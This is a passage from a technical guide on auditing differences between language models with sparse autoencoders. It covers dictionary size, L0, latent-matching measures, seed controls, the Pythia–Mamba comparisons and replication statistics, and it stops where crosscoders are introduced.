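Some latents in the larger SAEs were similar to several latents in the smaller one, which feature splitting does not explain. Leask and colleagues suggest that the larger SAEs combined separate features into single latents. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents can represent them with one latent each, but a blue square needs two active latents. A dictionary of nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary even if the model represents colour and shape separately.

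To test this, the researchers trained a second SAE, a *meta-SAE*, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of the GPT-2 SAEs. It had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. For each of 1,000 latents, GPT-4o-mini received descriptions of the parts and had to choose the original latent from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

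The parts also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size. When the researchers replaced the meta-SAE's decoder directions with the most similar ones from an ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE became only slightly less accurate.

Leask and colleagues conclude that small dictionaries are incomplete, that many latents in large ones are not atomic, and that no single size gives a canonical set of latents. They recommend choosing the size to suit the task. The evidence that latents are not atomic is somewhat weaker than the evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete, because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The Einstein latent may therefore contain something that its listed parts do not. The study covers two models and includes no dictionaries with millions of latents.

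### Why nobody can count a model's features this way

These results make "how many features does each model have?" a poor question to ask of an SAE. In the example of the coloured shapes, the answer would be six or nine depending on the dictionary, although the model is the same. One might hope that reconstruction would at least stop improving once the dictionary was large enough, but the GPT-2 SAEs show no such point:

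| Dictionary size | L0 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

Even the last doubling of the dictionary size reduced the error by more than 5%. If an auditor reported 30,000 features in the baseline and 25,000 in the modified model, the numbers would mainly reflect the chosen dictionary sizes and how many latents had died. The auditor can instead use SAEs to test whether one model needs a larger dictionary, or more active latents, to reach the same fit as the other.

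### A false difference between identical models

Suppose an auditor compares two identical models but trains a larger dictionary on the second. The first dictionary has the broad latent from the splitting example, which fires on 1,000 tokens. The second has the two narrow latents, which fire on 600 and 400 of those tokens.

Jaccard overlap is the number of tokens on which both latents fire, divided by the number on which at least one does. For the broad latent and its best match, it is 600/1,000 = 0.6. We can also compute the correlation between them, treating each as simply on or off. If the broad latent has activation density *p*, and the narrow one has density *q* and fires only where the broad one does, then

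$$r=\sqrt{\frac{q(1-p)}{p(1-q)}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{q}{p}}=\sqrt{0.6}\approx0.77,$$

where the approximation holds because both latents are rare. The other narrow latent has an overlap of 0.4 and a correlation of about 0.63.

If the auditor required a correlation of 0.8, the broad latent would seem to be missing from the second model and the two narrow ones would seem new, so the auditor would report three differences between identical models. With a cut-off of 0.7, the smaller narrow latent would still have no match.

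Comparing decoder directions would more readily match the narrow latents to the broad one. Their cosine similarities with it are 0.93 and 0.86, well above the cut-off for stitching. But this comparison does not work for separately trained models, because their residual streams are oriented differently.

Combining latents does work across models. Together, the two narrow latents fire on the same 1,000 tokens as the broad one, so their joint overlap with it is 1. The auditor should therefore try small groups of latents before reporting that a latent has no match.

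A difference in L0 can produce the same error without any splitting. If the second SAE has a lower L0 and its version of the latent fires only on the 600 strongest cases, the overlap is again 0.6.

### What goes wrong when L0 is too low

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that L0 has a correct value, roughly the number of features present on an average token, although researchers usually treat it as a trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction with no correct value. When L0 is below this value, an SAE can reconstruct more of the activation by mixing features that tend to occur together.

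A small case adapted from their proof shows the incentive. Take two perpendicular features of strength 1, and allow the SAE one active latent per token. The first feature occurs alone on 40% of tokens, and both occur together on another 40%. If each latent matches one feature, the SAE misses a feature whenever both are present, and the average squared error is 0.4. Now tilt the first latent to the direction (0.85, 0.53), so that it includes some of the second feature. The average error becomes

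$$0.4\times0.53^2+0.4\times(0.85-0.53)^2\approx0.15.$$

The tilted latent is a worse description of the model, but it has less than half the error.

Negative correlations between features cause mixing too. In an artificial model with five features, two of them present on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE from the correct dictionary and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents still moved away from the features. When one feature tended to occur with the others, the others' latents gained a positive component of it. When it tended not to occur with them, their latents gained a negative component of it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that a latent for French poetry could gain a meaningless negative component of "Harry Potter" in this way.

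The damage was greater in a model with 50 features, of which 11 were present on average. At an L0 of 5, every latent was affected. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features and held to the same L0 had an error of 4.88, so choosing between them by reconstruction error would have meant rejecting the correct one. In an audit, the model whose SAE fits better at a low L0 may simply have features that are easier to mix.

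### What goes wrong when L0 is too high

Setting L0 too high also mixes features, because the extra active latents let the SAE reconstruct the activations well with other combinations. But this seems to do less harm, since many latents were still correct at an L0 of 18 in the same 50-feature model.

SAEs also recovered better from a high L0 than from a low one. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training with an L0 of 20 and gradually reduced it to the correct value of 11, the SAE learned the right features. When they started at 2 and raised it to 11, many latents were still wrong at the end. An auditor should therefore not try to save time by training a sparse SAE first and then raising its L0.

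JumpReLU worked better than BatchTopK at high L0 on Gemma-2-2B, perhaps because each latent has its own threshold. BatchTopK uses a single threshold, so L0 may be too high for some latents and too low for others. This is a reason to prefer JumpReLU if an audit includes SAEs with several hundred active latents per token.

### Finding a reasonable L0

Nobody knows the correct L0 for a real model, but mixing leaves a trace in the dictionary. Latents that contain parts of the same features have more similar directions, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure the average similarity between all pairs of decoder directions:

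$$c_{\text{dec}}=\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}\lvert\cos(d_i,d_j)\rvert,$$

where *m* is the dictionary size. In the artificial models, this was lowest at or near the true L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. That was also roughly where small groups of latents worked best as classifiers on a set of more than 100 tasks. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so the paper considers most of them too sparse.

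An L0 of 200 is not a general rule. In the first-letter experiments, single latents worked best at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma-2-2B's layers and 50 to 100 in the second half, although Chanin and colleagues warned against inferring an optimal L0 from this because the results varied by letter. The tasks and SAEs also differed between the two studies. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend $c_{\text{dec}}$ mainly for ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low, because its curve is sometimes almost flat over a wide range.

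The right L0 also depends on the dictionary size. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used only 25 latents for the 50-feature model, the best L0 was about 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features were present at once on average. So if many latents die in one model's SAE, the same L0 may suit one SAE but not the other.

The two models may also need different L0 values. If the modified model represents more features on each token than the baseline, an L0 that suits the baseline will be too low for the modified model. Its latents will then be more likely to combine several features, and some will have no match among the baseline's latents, even if the modified model has every feature of the baseline.

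### How good the latents are under ideal conditions

*SynthSAEBench* tests SAEs on artificial activations with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. The features overlap, correlate and form hierarchies, and about 34 are present at once. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents because SAEs for real models probably also have fewer latents than there are features. The benchmark tests five SAE variants at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five seeds each.

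Matryoshka SAEs were the best variant at recovering the features, with an average F1 score of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for linear probes. As in the first-letter experiments, a higher L0 increased recall and lowered precision. Reconstruction was again a poor guide to the quality of the latents. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their active latents one at a time, had the best reconstruction but poor latents, and the Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed poorly despite having the best latents.

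An F1 score of 0.88 sounds high, but it can lead to a low overlap between two SAEs. Suppose each has a latent for the same feature, with precision and recall of 0.88. If their errors are independent and they almost never share a false alarm, their Jaccard overlap is only

$$\frac{0.88^2}{2-0.88^2}\approx0.63.$$

Two SAEs may well make some of the same errors, which would raise the overlap. Real activations may also be harder to describe than artificial ones, since the artificial features are single directions by design. An auditor who treats every overlap below 0.7 as a difference should expect many false positives.

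### Matching is worse when L0 differs

*Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) provides some direct evidence that differences in L0 make latents harder to match. The study paired latents from neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 by the similarity of their SAE weights, then tested the pairs by using the active latents at one layer to reconstruct the activations at the next.

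The pairs worked poorly in the first ten layers, where the L0 of the standard public SAEs varies widely, for example from 141 to 59 to 125 across layers 2, 3 and 4. When Balagansky and colleagues chose SAEs with more similar L0 values, the reconstructions explained significantly more variance. In a separate test of five sparsity levels at layers 20 and 21, the variance explained was highest at an L0 of about 70. The researchers suggest that accurate matching becomes harder with more than 100 active latents.

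This study compares layers of one model and evaluates the pairs by reconstruction, so it does not show how large the effect would be between two models. The direction of the effect is still plausible, because if L0 changes a latent's precision and recall, two latents for the same feature will fire on different tokens when their SAEs have different L0 values.

### Sweeping both settings

Since no single setting is right for both models, the auditor should train SAEs at several dictionary sizes and L0 values and see which differences persist. A reasonable grid has sizes of 8,192, 32,768 and 131,072 and L0 values of 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400, which makes 15 SAEs per model at each layer. Comparing the looped transformer with one baseline at one layer would take 30 SAEs, some of which may already be in the run list. The auditor should adjust the learning rate and number of training tokens for dictionary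 size in the same way for both models.

1. **Compare whole curves.** For each model and size, plot the fraction of variance explained and the raw loss increase against L0. A commenter on Bussmann and Leask's post recommends always judging error and L0 together, because it is easy to misjudge a run that is better on one and worse on the other. If one model's curve is higher at every size and L0, its activations are easier to reconstruct sparsely.

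2. **Set aside values of L0 that are clearly too low.** Compute $c_{\text{dec}}$ for the live latents of each SAE and look for the sharp rise at low L0. If it begins at about 50 in one model and 150 in the other, a comparison at 100 would be unfair to the second.

3. **Match the SAEs twice.** Compare latents once between SAEs with equal L0, and once between SAEs that explain equal variance. Suppose the results at one size were as follows:

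| Invented example | Baseline variance explained | Modified model variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| L0 = 50 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| L0 = 100 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| L0 = 200 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

To compare the SAEs at equal L0, the auditor would use both at an L0 of 100, where the baseline's SAE explains more variance. This can make the modified model seem to lack features that its SAE had too few active latents to represent. Comparing the baseline's SAE at an L0 of 100 with the modified model's at 200 equalizes variance explained and allows for this problem, but the difference in L0 may itself make matching worse. A latent that is unmatched in only one of the comparisons is weak evidence that the models differ.

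4. **Trace unmatched latents through the sizes.** Directions are comparable between SAEs trained on the same model, so stitching can show where a latent came from. If the modified model's largest dictionary has a latent with no match in the baseline, the auditor can look for similar directions in the modified model's smaller dictionaries. If there is a broader latent there, and the baseline has a match for it, the supposed new feature may only be the result of splitting.

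5. **Include a control that should fail.** *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tests evaluation methods on 35 SAEs trained on the data from *SynthSAEBench*, together with deliberately broken SAEs, including ones with random weights. An auditor can put a random SAE through the same matching procedure. If many of its latents find matches, the criterion is too loose.

6. **Keep only the differences that persist.** The auditor should decide before looking at the latents which settings count. A rare feature may have a latent only in the largest dictionaries, so it would be too strict to require one at every size. A fairer rule for a missing feature is that the baseline has the latent at two or more neighbouring settings, and that no latent or small group of latents matches it anywhere in the modified model's sweep. That search should include dictionaries larger than the one in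 which the baseline's latent first appeared.

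## Matching latents and allowing for differences between training runs

Before reporting that a latent has no match, an auditor needs a measure of how similar two latents are. The auditor also needs to know how many latents go unmatched when the architecture stays the same, because most of the latents learned by two SAEs can differ even when both are trained on the same model.

### Comparing when latents fire

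The obvious measure is the cosine similarity of two decoder directions but, as the previous section noted, it does not work for separately trained models. To see why, suppose we rotate a model's residual stream by a matrix *R* and adjust the weights to match, so that every activation *x* becomes *Rx* and the output stays the same. If we rotate the SAE too, its encoder becomes $ER^\top$, its decoder $RD$ and its offset *Rb*. Since $R^\top R$ is the identity, its latents' activations are

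$$\sigma\big(ER^\top(Rx-Rb)+c\big)=\sigma\big(E(x-b)+c\big)=z.$$

Every latent fires on the same tokens and as strongly as before, but its decoder direction has changed from $d_i$ to $Rd_i$. For a random rotation in 768 dimensions, the cosine between the two typically has a magnitude of about 0.04. The best match among 24,576 unrelated directions would have a cosine of about 0.15, so the true partner would not stand out.

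Two models trained from different random initial weights have activation spaces with unrelated orientations, so the cosine similarity between their latents' decoder vectors doesn't show whether the latents match. If the models' widths also differ, the cosine isn't defined. But both models can process the same tokens, so an auditor can compare latents by their activations on those tokens.

Write $a_t$ and $b_t$ for the activations of two latents on token *t*. Their Pearson correlation is

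$$r(a,b)=\frac{\sum_t(a_t-\bar a)(b_t-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_t(a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t(b_t-\bar b)^2}},$$

where the bars denote averages over all tokens, including the many on which a latent is inactive. A latent's maximum pairwise Pearson correlation is its highest correlation with any latent of the other model:

$$\rho_i^{A\to B}=\max_j\, r(a_i,b_j).$$

Jaccard overlap, introduced in the previous section, depends only on which tokens the latents fire on, not on how strongly they fire.

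The two measures can disagree badly, as these invented cases show. Both assume a large sample in which the latents are rare.

| First latent | Second latent | Jaccard | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, 1, 1 on four tokens | 1, 1, 1, 5 on the same tokens | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| 10 on ten tokens | 10 on the same ten, and 0.5 on 90 others | 0.10 | 0.99 |

The latents in the first row could have the same theme but respond most strongly to different examples. In the second row, one latent has many weak firings, which count fully toward Jaccard similarity but barely affect Pearson correlation. Reporting both measures guards against either problem. Setting a minimum activation for Jaccard also helps, as does leaving out latents that fire too rarely in the sample to judge.

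### Best match or one-to-one assignment

The auditor must also decide which pairs of latents to count. In a best-match search, each latent takes its most similar counterpart, even if another latent has taken the same one. In a one-to-one assignment, each latent gets a partner of its own, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. Take two dictionaries of two latents each, with these similarities:

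| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| $a_2$ | 0.8 | 0.1 |

In a search from *A* to *B*, both latents in *A* match $b_1$ best, with an average similarity of 0.85. In a search from *B* to *A*, both latents in *B* match $a_1$ best, with an average of 0.75. The best one-to-one assignment pairs $a_1$ with $b_2$ and $a_2$ with $b_1$, for an average of 0.70. With a cut-off of 0.7, this assignment would leave $a_1$ unmatched, although $a_1$ belongs to the most similar pair in the table.

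Best-match search favors larger dictionaries, because adding latents to the other dictionary can raise a latent's best score but never lower it. One-to-one assignment always leaves some latents unmatched when the dictionaries differ in size. Feature splitting leaves more unmatched, because a broad latent in one dictionary can be paired with only one of its narrow counterparts in the other.

Best-match search suits testing a claim that something is missing, because such a claim requires that no adequate counterpart exists. The auditor should run the search in both directions, with the same number of live latents and the same number of layers to search each way. One-to-one assignment is better for estimating how many latents two dictionaries share.

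### How far two SAEs of one model agree

SAEs can learn different latents even when they are trained on the same model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations and changed only the random seed for the initial weights. They trained their first two SAEs, with 32,768 latents each, on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

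Because the SAEs were trained on the same model, the researchers could compare their directions. They ran the Hungarian algorithm separately on the encoder and decoder directions. They called a latent shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents qualified. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

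The figures were essentially as low when the researchers used best-match search instead of forcing latents into pairs, and most latents' assigned partner was also their most similar one. Some of the unmatched latents, which the researchers called orphans, were meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its firings well. Its assigned partner in the other SAE fired on fragments inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was 0.10. An auditor who had found that latent in only one of two models might well have reported a real difference in legal knowledge.

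Training more SAEs recovers some of the missing latents. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one of them still had no match in the other eight. This share fell slowly as SAEs were added, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline significantly better than one that falls to zero. An auditor should therefore search all the SAEs trained on the modified model before calling a latent missing, but some latents will still lack a match only because training runs differ.

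On Pythia-160M, Paulo and Belrose also found that larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. A larger dictionary gives each latent more candidates to match, but its latents tend to be harder to reproduce. On GPT-2, SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs.

Their paper also weakens one piece of evidence from the previous section. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told them that every Gemma Scope SAE started from the same random seed. Balagansky and colleagues used those SAEs to match latents between neighbouring layers by their weights, so the shared seed probably improved their matches.

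### Which latents recur

Later studies also found that stability varies greatly, though their percentages are hard to compare. *FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) matched decoder directions one-to-one with the same 0.7 cut-off. For SAEs trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text, the shared fraction was 54% for GPT-2 but only 11% for Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama figure is far below the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found for a model of the same size, even though *FaithfulSAE* did not require the encoder directions to agree. The Llama SAEs were trained on only 150 million tokens, which may explain part of the gap.

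The shared fraction also depended on the training text. On Pythia-2.8B, it was 29% for SAEs trained on text the model had generated and 13% for SAEs trained on the FLAN instruction dataset.

Papers define sharing differently. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three scores for each pair of SAEs: the average best cosine, the fraction of latents whose best cosine exceeds 0.7, and the fraction that meets a stricter test like Paulo and Belrose's. It also ignores the sign of the cosine, so two latents that add opposite vectors can count as similar. An auditor should compare a result only with controls that use the same definition.

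L0 can affect the stability of latents across seeds even more than model size does. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of latents were stable across seeds at *k* = 64 and 56% at *k* = 128, but almost none at *k* = 256, all after a billion training tokens. An auditor who raises L0 to avoid mixing features, as the previous section advised, may therefore get latents that are not reproducible. The sweep suggested there includes L0 values of 200 and 400, and each needs its own seed control.

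The same paper predicts which latents will be stable from six statistics of a single training run. Given one stable and one unstable latent at *k* = 64, the prediction ranks the stable one higher about 87% of the time, compared with 61% for firing frequency alone. The prediction is useful for screening, but it still produces many errors across thousands of latents.

Results also conflict on whether TopK makes SAEs less consistent between training runs. *Position* (2025), which argues that SAE research should prioritize consistency, trained SAEs on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. TopK SAEs were significantly more consistent than standard ones on this data, the opposite of Paulo and Belrose's result. But the TopK SAEs had the correct dictionary size and the correct *k*, which nobody knows for a language model.

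An unstable latent may still reflect something real. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that stable latents accounted for most of the autoencoder's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve predictions. Unstable latents had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. In an artificial model, however, groups of unstable latents covered the same few dimensions in every run, although the individual latents differed.

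For example, suppose one SAE covers a plane with directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another uses 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can rebuild any vector in the plane using at most two active latents. Yet the closest directions in the two sets are 60 degrees apart, so no pair has a cosine above 0.5, and a cut-off of 0.7 would leave all six latents unmatched. Before reporting a group of unmatched latents as lost, the auditor can test whether the other model's latents jointly predict their activations.

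### Similar directions with different effects

A high cosine does not guarantee that two latents do the same thing, because they can point the same way and fire on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this by ablation, which here means subtracting a latent's contribution from the activations and running the rest of the model. Li ablated a latent and then, separately, its match in an SAE trained from another seed. If the first ablation changes the model's output by δ and the second by δ′, the error is

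$$\epsilon=\frac{\sum\lVert\delta'-\delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\delta\rVert^2},$$

summed over a set of images. A pair passed if ε was at most 0.25.

The models were vision encoders, which turn images into vectors. Li tested three settings with five SAEs each, for 2,560 matched pairs per setting. The pass rates were 12%, 41% and 70%. None of the 3,200 control pairs in each setting passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions, and neither did any of the 4,608 pairs with shuffled matches.

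In the setting with the lowest pass rate, 208 of the 512 pairs with both encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 failed. We can see why by comparing what the two latents add to the activations at the edited layer. There, the equivalent of ε is

$$1+r^2-2rc\rho,$$

where *c* is the cosine of the decoder directions, ρ is the cosine of the two latents' activations across tokens, and *r* is the size of the second latent's activations relative to the first's. Whatever *r* is, this cannot fall below $1-(c\rho)^2$. To get it down to 0.25, *cρ* must be at least 0.87. Two latents with a decoder cosine of 0.7 would miss this bound even if they fired on exactly the same tokens.

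Applying the 0.25 bound to this quantity wrongly predicted the outcome of the full test for 23 to 34 pairs per setting, compared with 57 to 86 for a rule based on the encoder and decoder cosines. Li added the first rule after seeing the main results, but it also beat the cosine rule on new images and on a second sample of latents. The experiments would need repeating on language models, but they suggest that 0.7 is a lenient cut-off if "the same latent" means one with the same effect on the model.

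### Pythia and Mamba

The most detailed study across architectures, the preprint *Towards Universality* (2024), compares these sources of disagreement. It uses Pythia-160M, a transformer, and Mamba-130M, a state space model. Both models were trained on the Pile, use the same tokenizer and have a width of 768, but Pythia has 12 layers and Mamba has 24. Wang, Ge and colleagues trained an L1-penalised SAE with 24,576 latents on the residual stream after every layer of each model.

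Researchers ran Pythia and Mamba on a million tokens of OpenWebText and found each Pythia latent's highest correlation with any Mamba latent. As controls, they repeated the comparison with a Pythia model trained from a different seed and with a second set of SAEs for the original Pythia. The average correlations were 0.74 with Mamba, 0.76 with the other Pythia and 0.81 with the second set of SAEs. Changing the architecture seemed to lower the average by only 0.02 more than changing the seed did.

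The version published at the ICLR conference, *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025), uses a million tokens of SlimPajama for its main experiment, and the averages are 0.681, 0.725 and 0.806. The gap between architectures and model seeds is therefore 0.044, more than twice the preprint's figure. The old averages survive in the paper as a check on other text. It also includes several more checks:

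| Setting | Pythia to Mamba | Pythia to other Pythia | Two sets of SAEs | Gap due to architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.806 | 0.044 |
| OpenWebText | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Computer code | 0.745 | 0.782 | 0.806 | 0.037 |
| L1 penalty halved | 0.673 | 0.717 | 0.800 | 0.044 |
| L1 penalty doubled | 0.720 | 0.766 | 0.833 | 0.046 |
| Dictionary size doubled | 0.701 | 0.733 | 0.795 | 0.032 |
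| TopK SAEs | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.726 | 0.037 |
| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.878 | 0.055 |

The gap has the same sign in all eight rows, which suggests that the sign doesn't depend on the SAE settings or the text. But seven of the rows use the same three small models, so the rows are not eight independent confirmations. The last row uses new models, but its control is another release of Pythia-2.8B, whose training may have differed in more than the seed.

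The main experiment also shows how much each change adds to the disagreement. Two identical dictionaries would score 1. Retraining the SAEs lowers the score by 0.194, retraining the model lowers it by another 0.081, and changing the architecture lowers it by a further 0.044. Without the two controls, an auditor could have attributed the whole shortfall of 0.319 to Mamba.

Wang and colleagues also checked how high the score would be by chance. When they replaced the Mamba SAEs with random ones of the same size and sparsity, the average score was below 0.2. Neurons matched much less well than latents. Pythia's MLP neurons had an average score of 0.291 with their nearest equivalents in Mamba, and fewer than 15% scored above 0.4, whereas over 55% of SAE latents scored above 0.7. The neuron average was still well above the random baseline of 0.078 for neurons, which indicates some similarity,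 although Wang and colleagues reported almost none in the preprint.

### Two problems with the controls

The search in Mamba covered all 24 layers, or 589,824 latents. If the search in the second Pythia covered all 12 of its layers, it had only 294,912 candidates. The larger pool would then favor Mamba in a best-match search, so the true gap could be somewhat larger than 0.044.

The result also depends on the direction of the search. Mamba's latents had an average best correlation of 0.74 with Pythia's, higher than the 0.71 and 0.72 between the two Pythia models, even though those two share an architecture. The paper attributes this to Mamba's larger share of simple latents, which are easier to match. A fair control for this direction would need a second Mamba model, which the paper doesn't include.

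Wang and colleagues also repeated the experiment with RWKV-169M, which processes text recurrently, and described the results as nearly the same. The published averages are less uniform than that:

| Latents from | Matched with Pythia | Matched with Mamba | Matched with RWKV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.72 (other seed) | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Mamba | 0.74 | – | 0.71 |
| RWKV | 0.49 | 0.55 | – |

For Pythia's latents, the gap to RWKV is about 0.11, more than twice the gap to Mamba. RWKV's latents match poorly with those of both other models, which could mean that its representations are unusual or just that its SAEs are worse. The preprint mentions SAE training as a possible cause and does not claim that Mamba is closer to transformers than RWKV is. A second RWKV model and a second set of SAEs for the first one would help separate these explanations.

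### What a small average gap can hide

A gap of 0.02 or 0.04 supports the claim that most Pythia latents have about as good a match in Mamba as in another Pythia, but it does not show that every latent does. The same gap could arise if all the latents matched slightly worse in Mamba, or if a few had no counterpart there and nearly all the others matched equally well.

We can estimate how many missing features the average could hide. Suppose a Pythia latent with no counterpart in Mamba scores about 0.2, roughly the random baseline, and the rest match as well as in the model-seed control. With the preprint's averages, each latent without a counterpart would score about 0.56 lower than in the control, so 3.6% of them would produce the gap of 0.02. That is about 10,500 of the 294,912 latents in Pythia's 12 dictionaries. With the published averages, the same calculation gives 8.4%, or nearly 25,000.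 These figures do not estimate how many features Mamba actually lacks.

The researchers also compared individual latents by subtracting each one's best correlation in the other Pythia from its best correlation in Mamba. In the published version, more than 60% of the differences had an absolute value below 0.05, and 90% lay between −0.23 and 0.07. The preprint's 90% range was −0.22 to 0.14. If the published range leaves out equal shares at each end, about 14,700 latents had a best correlation in Mamba that was more than 0.23 lower than in the other Pythia.

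Some of those differences may be due to architecture, but we cannot tell how many without knowing how much the score varies between seeds. A third Pythia would have made it possible to subtract each latent's best correlation in the second Pythia from its best correlation in the third. The spread of these differences would show how much the score varies without a change of architecture.

The average also depends heavily on simple latents. Latents with correlations close to 1 typically fire on a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a digit. More complex latents mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.8, and those below 0.2 were usually uninterpretable. One Pythia latent fired on particular kinds of intellectual work, such as a treatise or a hymn, while its match in Mamba fired on long words connected with books, videos and events. Latents like these can share a theme but correlate weakly because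 they respond most strongly to different examples.

Wang and colleagues therefore could not separate genuine differences from complex latents that had matched imperfectly, and they write that they "fail to identify any architecture-specific feature". Subtracting the model-seed score should cancel some of the effect of complexity. But their evidence about complexity is fairly weak, because it relies on ratings by GPT-4o, and these shared only 29% of their variance with human ratings of 64 latents.

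An auditor can reduce the problem by reporting results separately for latents that fire almost entirely on one token. Any two models with the same tokenizer are likely to have many such latents, even if they process text differently. Breaking down the remaining results by layer and activation density would show whether a small average gap hides a larger one among more complex latents. The Jaccard study of Mamba-130m and Pythia-70m, discussed in a later section, needs the same kind of breakdown.

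### The estimate to report

The main result should be the similarity across architectures minus the similarity between model seeds. Write $S(X\to Y)$ for the average best correlation of model *X*'s latents in model *Y*, with $B_1,B_2,\dots$ for the baselines and $M_1,M_2,\dots$ for the modified models. Then

$$\Delta_{B\to M}=\operatorname{mean}_{i,j}S(B_i\to M_j)-\operatorname{mean}_{i\ne j}S(B_i\to B_j),$$

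$$\Delta_{M\to B}=\operatorname{mean}_{i,j}S(M_i\to B_j)-\operatorname{mean}_{i\ne j}S(M_i\to M_j).$$

Both terms in each formula start from the same model's latents, so a large share of simple latents raises both. A negative $\Delta_{B\to M}$ means that baseline latents match less well in the modified model than in other baselines, and a negative $\Delta_{M\to B}$ means that the modified model's latents match less well in the baseline than in other modified models. In this notation, Wang and colleagues' main result is $\Delta_{B\to M}=-0.044$. $\Delta_{M\to B}$ cannot be calculated from their experiment.

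All comparisons should use the same text, dictionary size, L0 and number of layers to search. The auditor should also report the raw averages and the SAE-seed score. If SAEs of the same model agree poorly, a Δ near zero may only mean the method is too noisy to detect a difference.

The same approach works for counting missing latents. Suppose 900 of $B_1$'s latents have a good match in $B_2$ but none in $M_1$. The control is the number that have a good match in $B_2$ but none in $B_3$. If the control is 700, the architecture may account for about 200 of the 900, but we do not know which 200. The best candidates are latents with a match in every baseline and in none of the modified models. The auditor should check these on new text, because the most extreme cases out of thousands will include some flukes.

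### Counting models as replications

All the latents from one model depend on the same initial weights and training run. If that run happened to produce an unusual model, many of its latents would match badly for the same reason, and adding more latents would not average this out. Results based on hundreds of thousands of latents can therefore look more precise than they are.

Suppose the average similarity varies between pairs of trained models with standard deviation τ, and that latents within a pair vary around their average with standard deviation *s*. With *J* independent pairs and *n* latents in each, the standard error of the overall average is

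$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{J}+\frac{s^2}{Jn}}.$$

With invented values of τ = 0.02 and *s* = 0.3, one pair and 294,912 latents, the second term alone would give a standard error of about 0.0006. The full formula gives 0.02, roughly 36 times as much. A gap is the difference between two such averages, so its standard error would be about 0.028 if the averages were independent. A gap of 0.044 would then be only about 1.6 standard errors from zero, although a test that treated latents as independent would give an overwhelmingly significant result.

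A single pair of models is not enough to estimate τ. Wang and colleagues' significance test, which repeats the random baseline 16 times, shows that the matches between Pythia and Mamba are better than chance, but not that the gap of 0.044 would recur with newly trained models. Li acknowledges a similar limit, because the intervals come from resampling latents while the trained SAEs stay fixed, so they measure only the spread over latents.

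The auditor must therefore estimate the uncertainty from several trained models of each architecture. Three looped transformers and three baselines give nine pairs across architectures and three within each. These 15 pairs are not independent either, because each model appears in five of them. A permutation test can allow for this. The auditor averages each pair's similarity over the two directions, then calculates how much more similar the models are within architectures than across them. The auditor repeats this calculation for every way of dividing the six models into two groups of three. If architecture makes no difference, the true division should not give an unusually large result.

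| Models per architecture | Possible divisions | Smallest possible *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 35 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 126 | 0.008 |

With three models of each kind, this test cannot reach the usual 0.05 threshold even if the separation is perfect, so a firm statistical claim requires at least four models per architecture. With three, the auditor can still report Δ, the values for all 15 pairs, and how much Δ changes when any one model is left out. Training extra SAEs on the same models makes each pair's score less noisy, but it does not increase the number of models.

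## Training one dictionary on both models with a crosscoder

Matching latents between separately trained SAEs is noisy, because two SAEs can learn different latents even from the same model. A crosscoder avoids this matching by learning one dictionary for both models. Each latent has a single activation on a token, but a separate decoder direction for each model.

Write $x_B$ and $x_M$ for the baseline's and the modified model's activations on the same token. The crosscoder of Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, then computes

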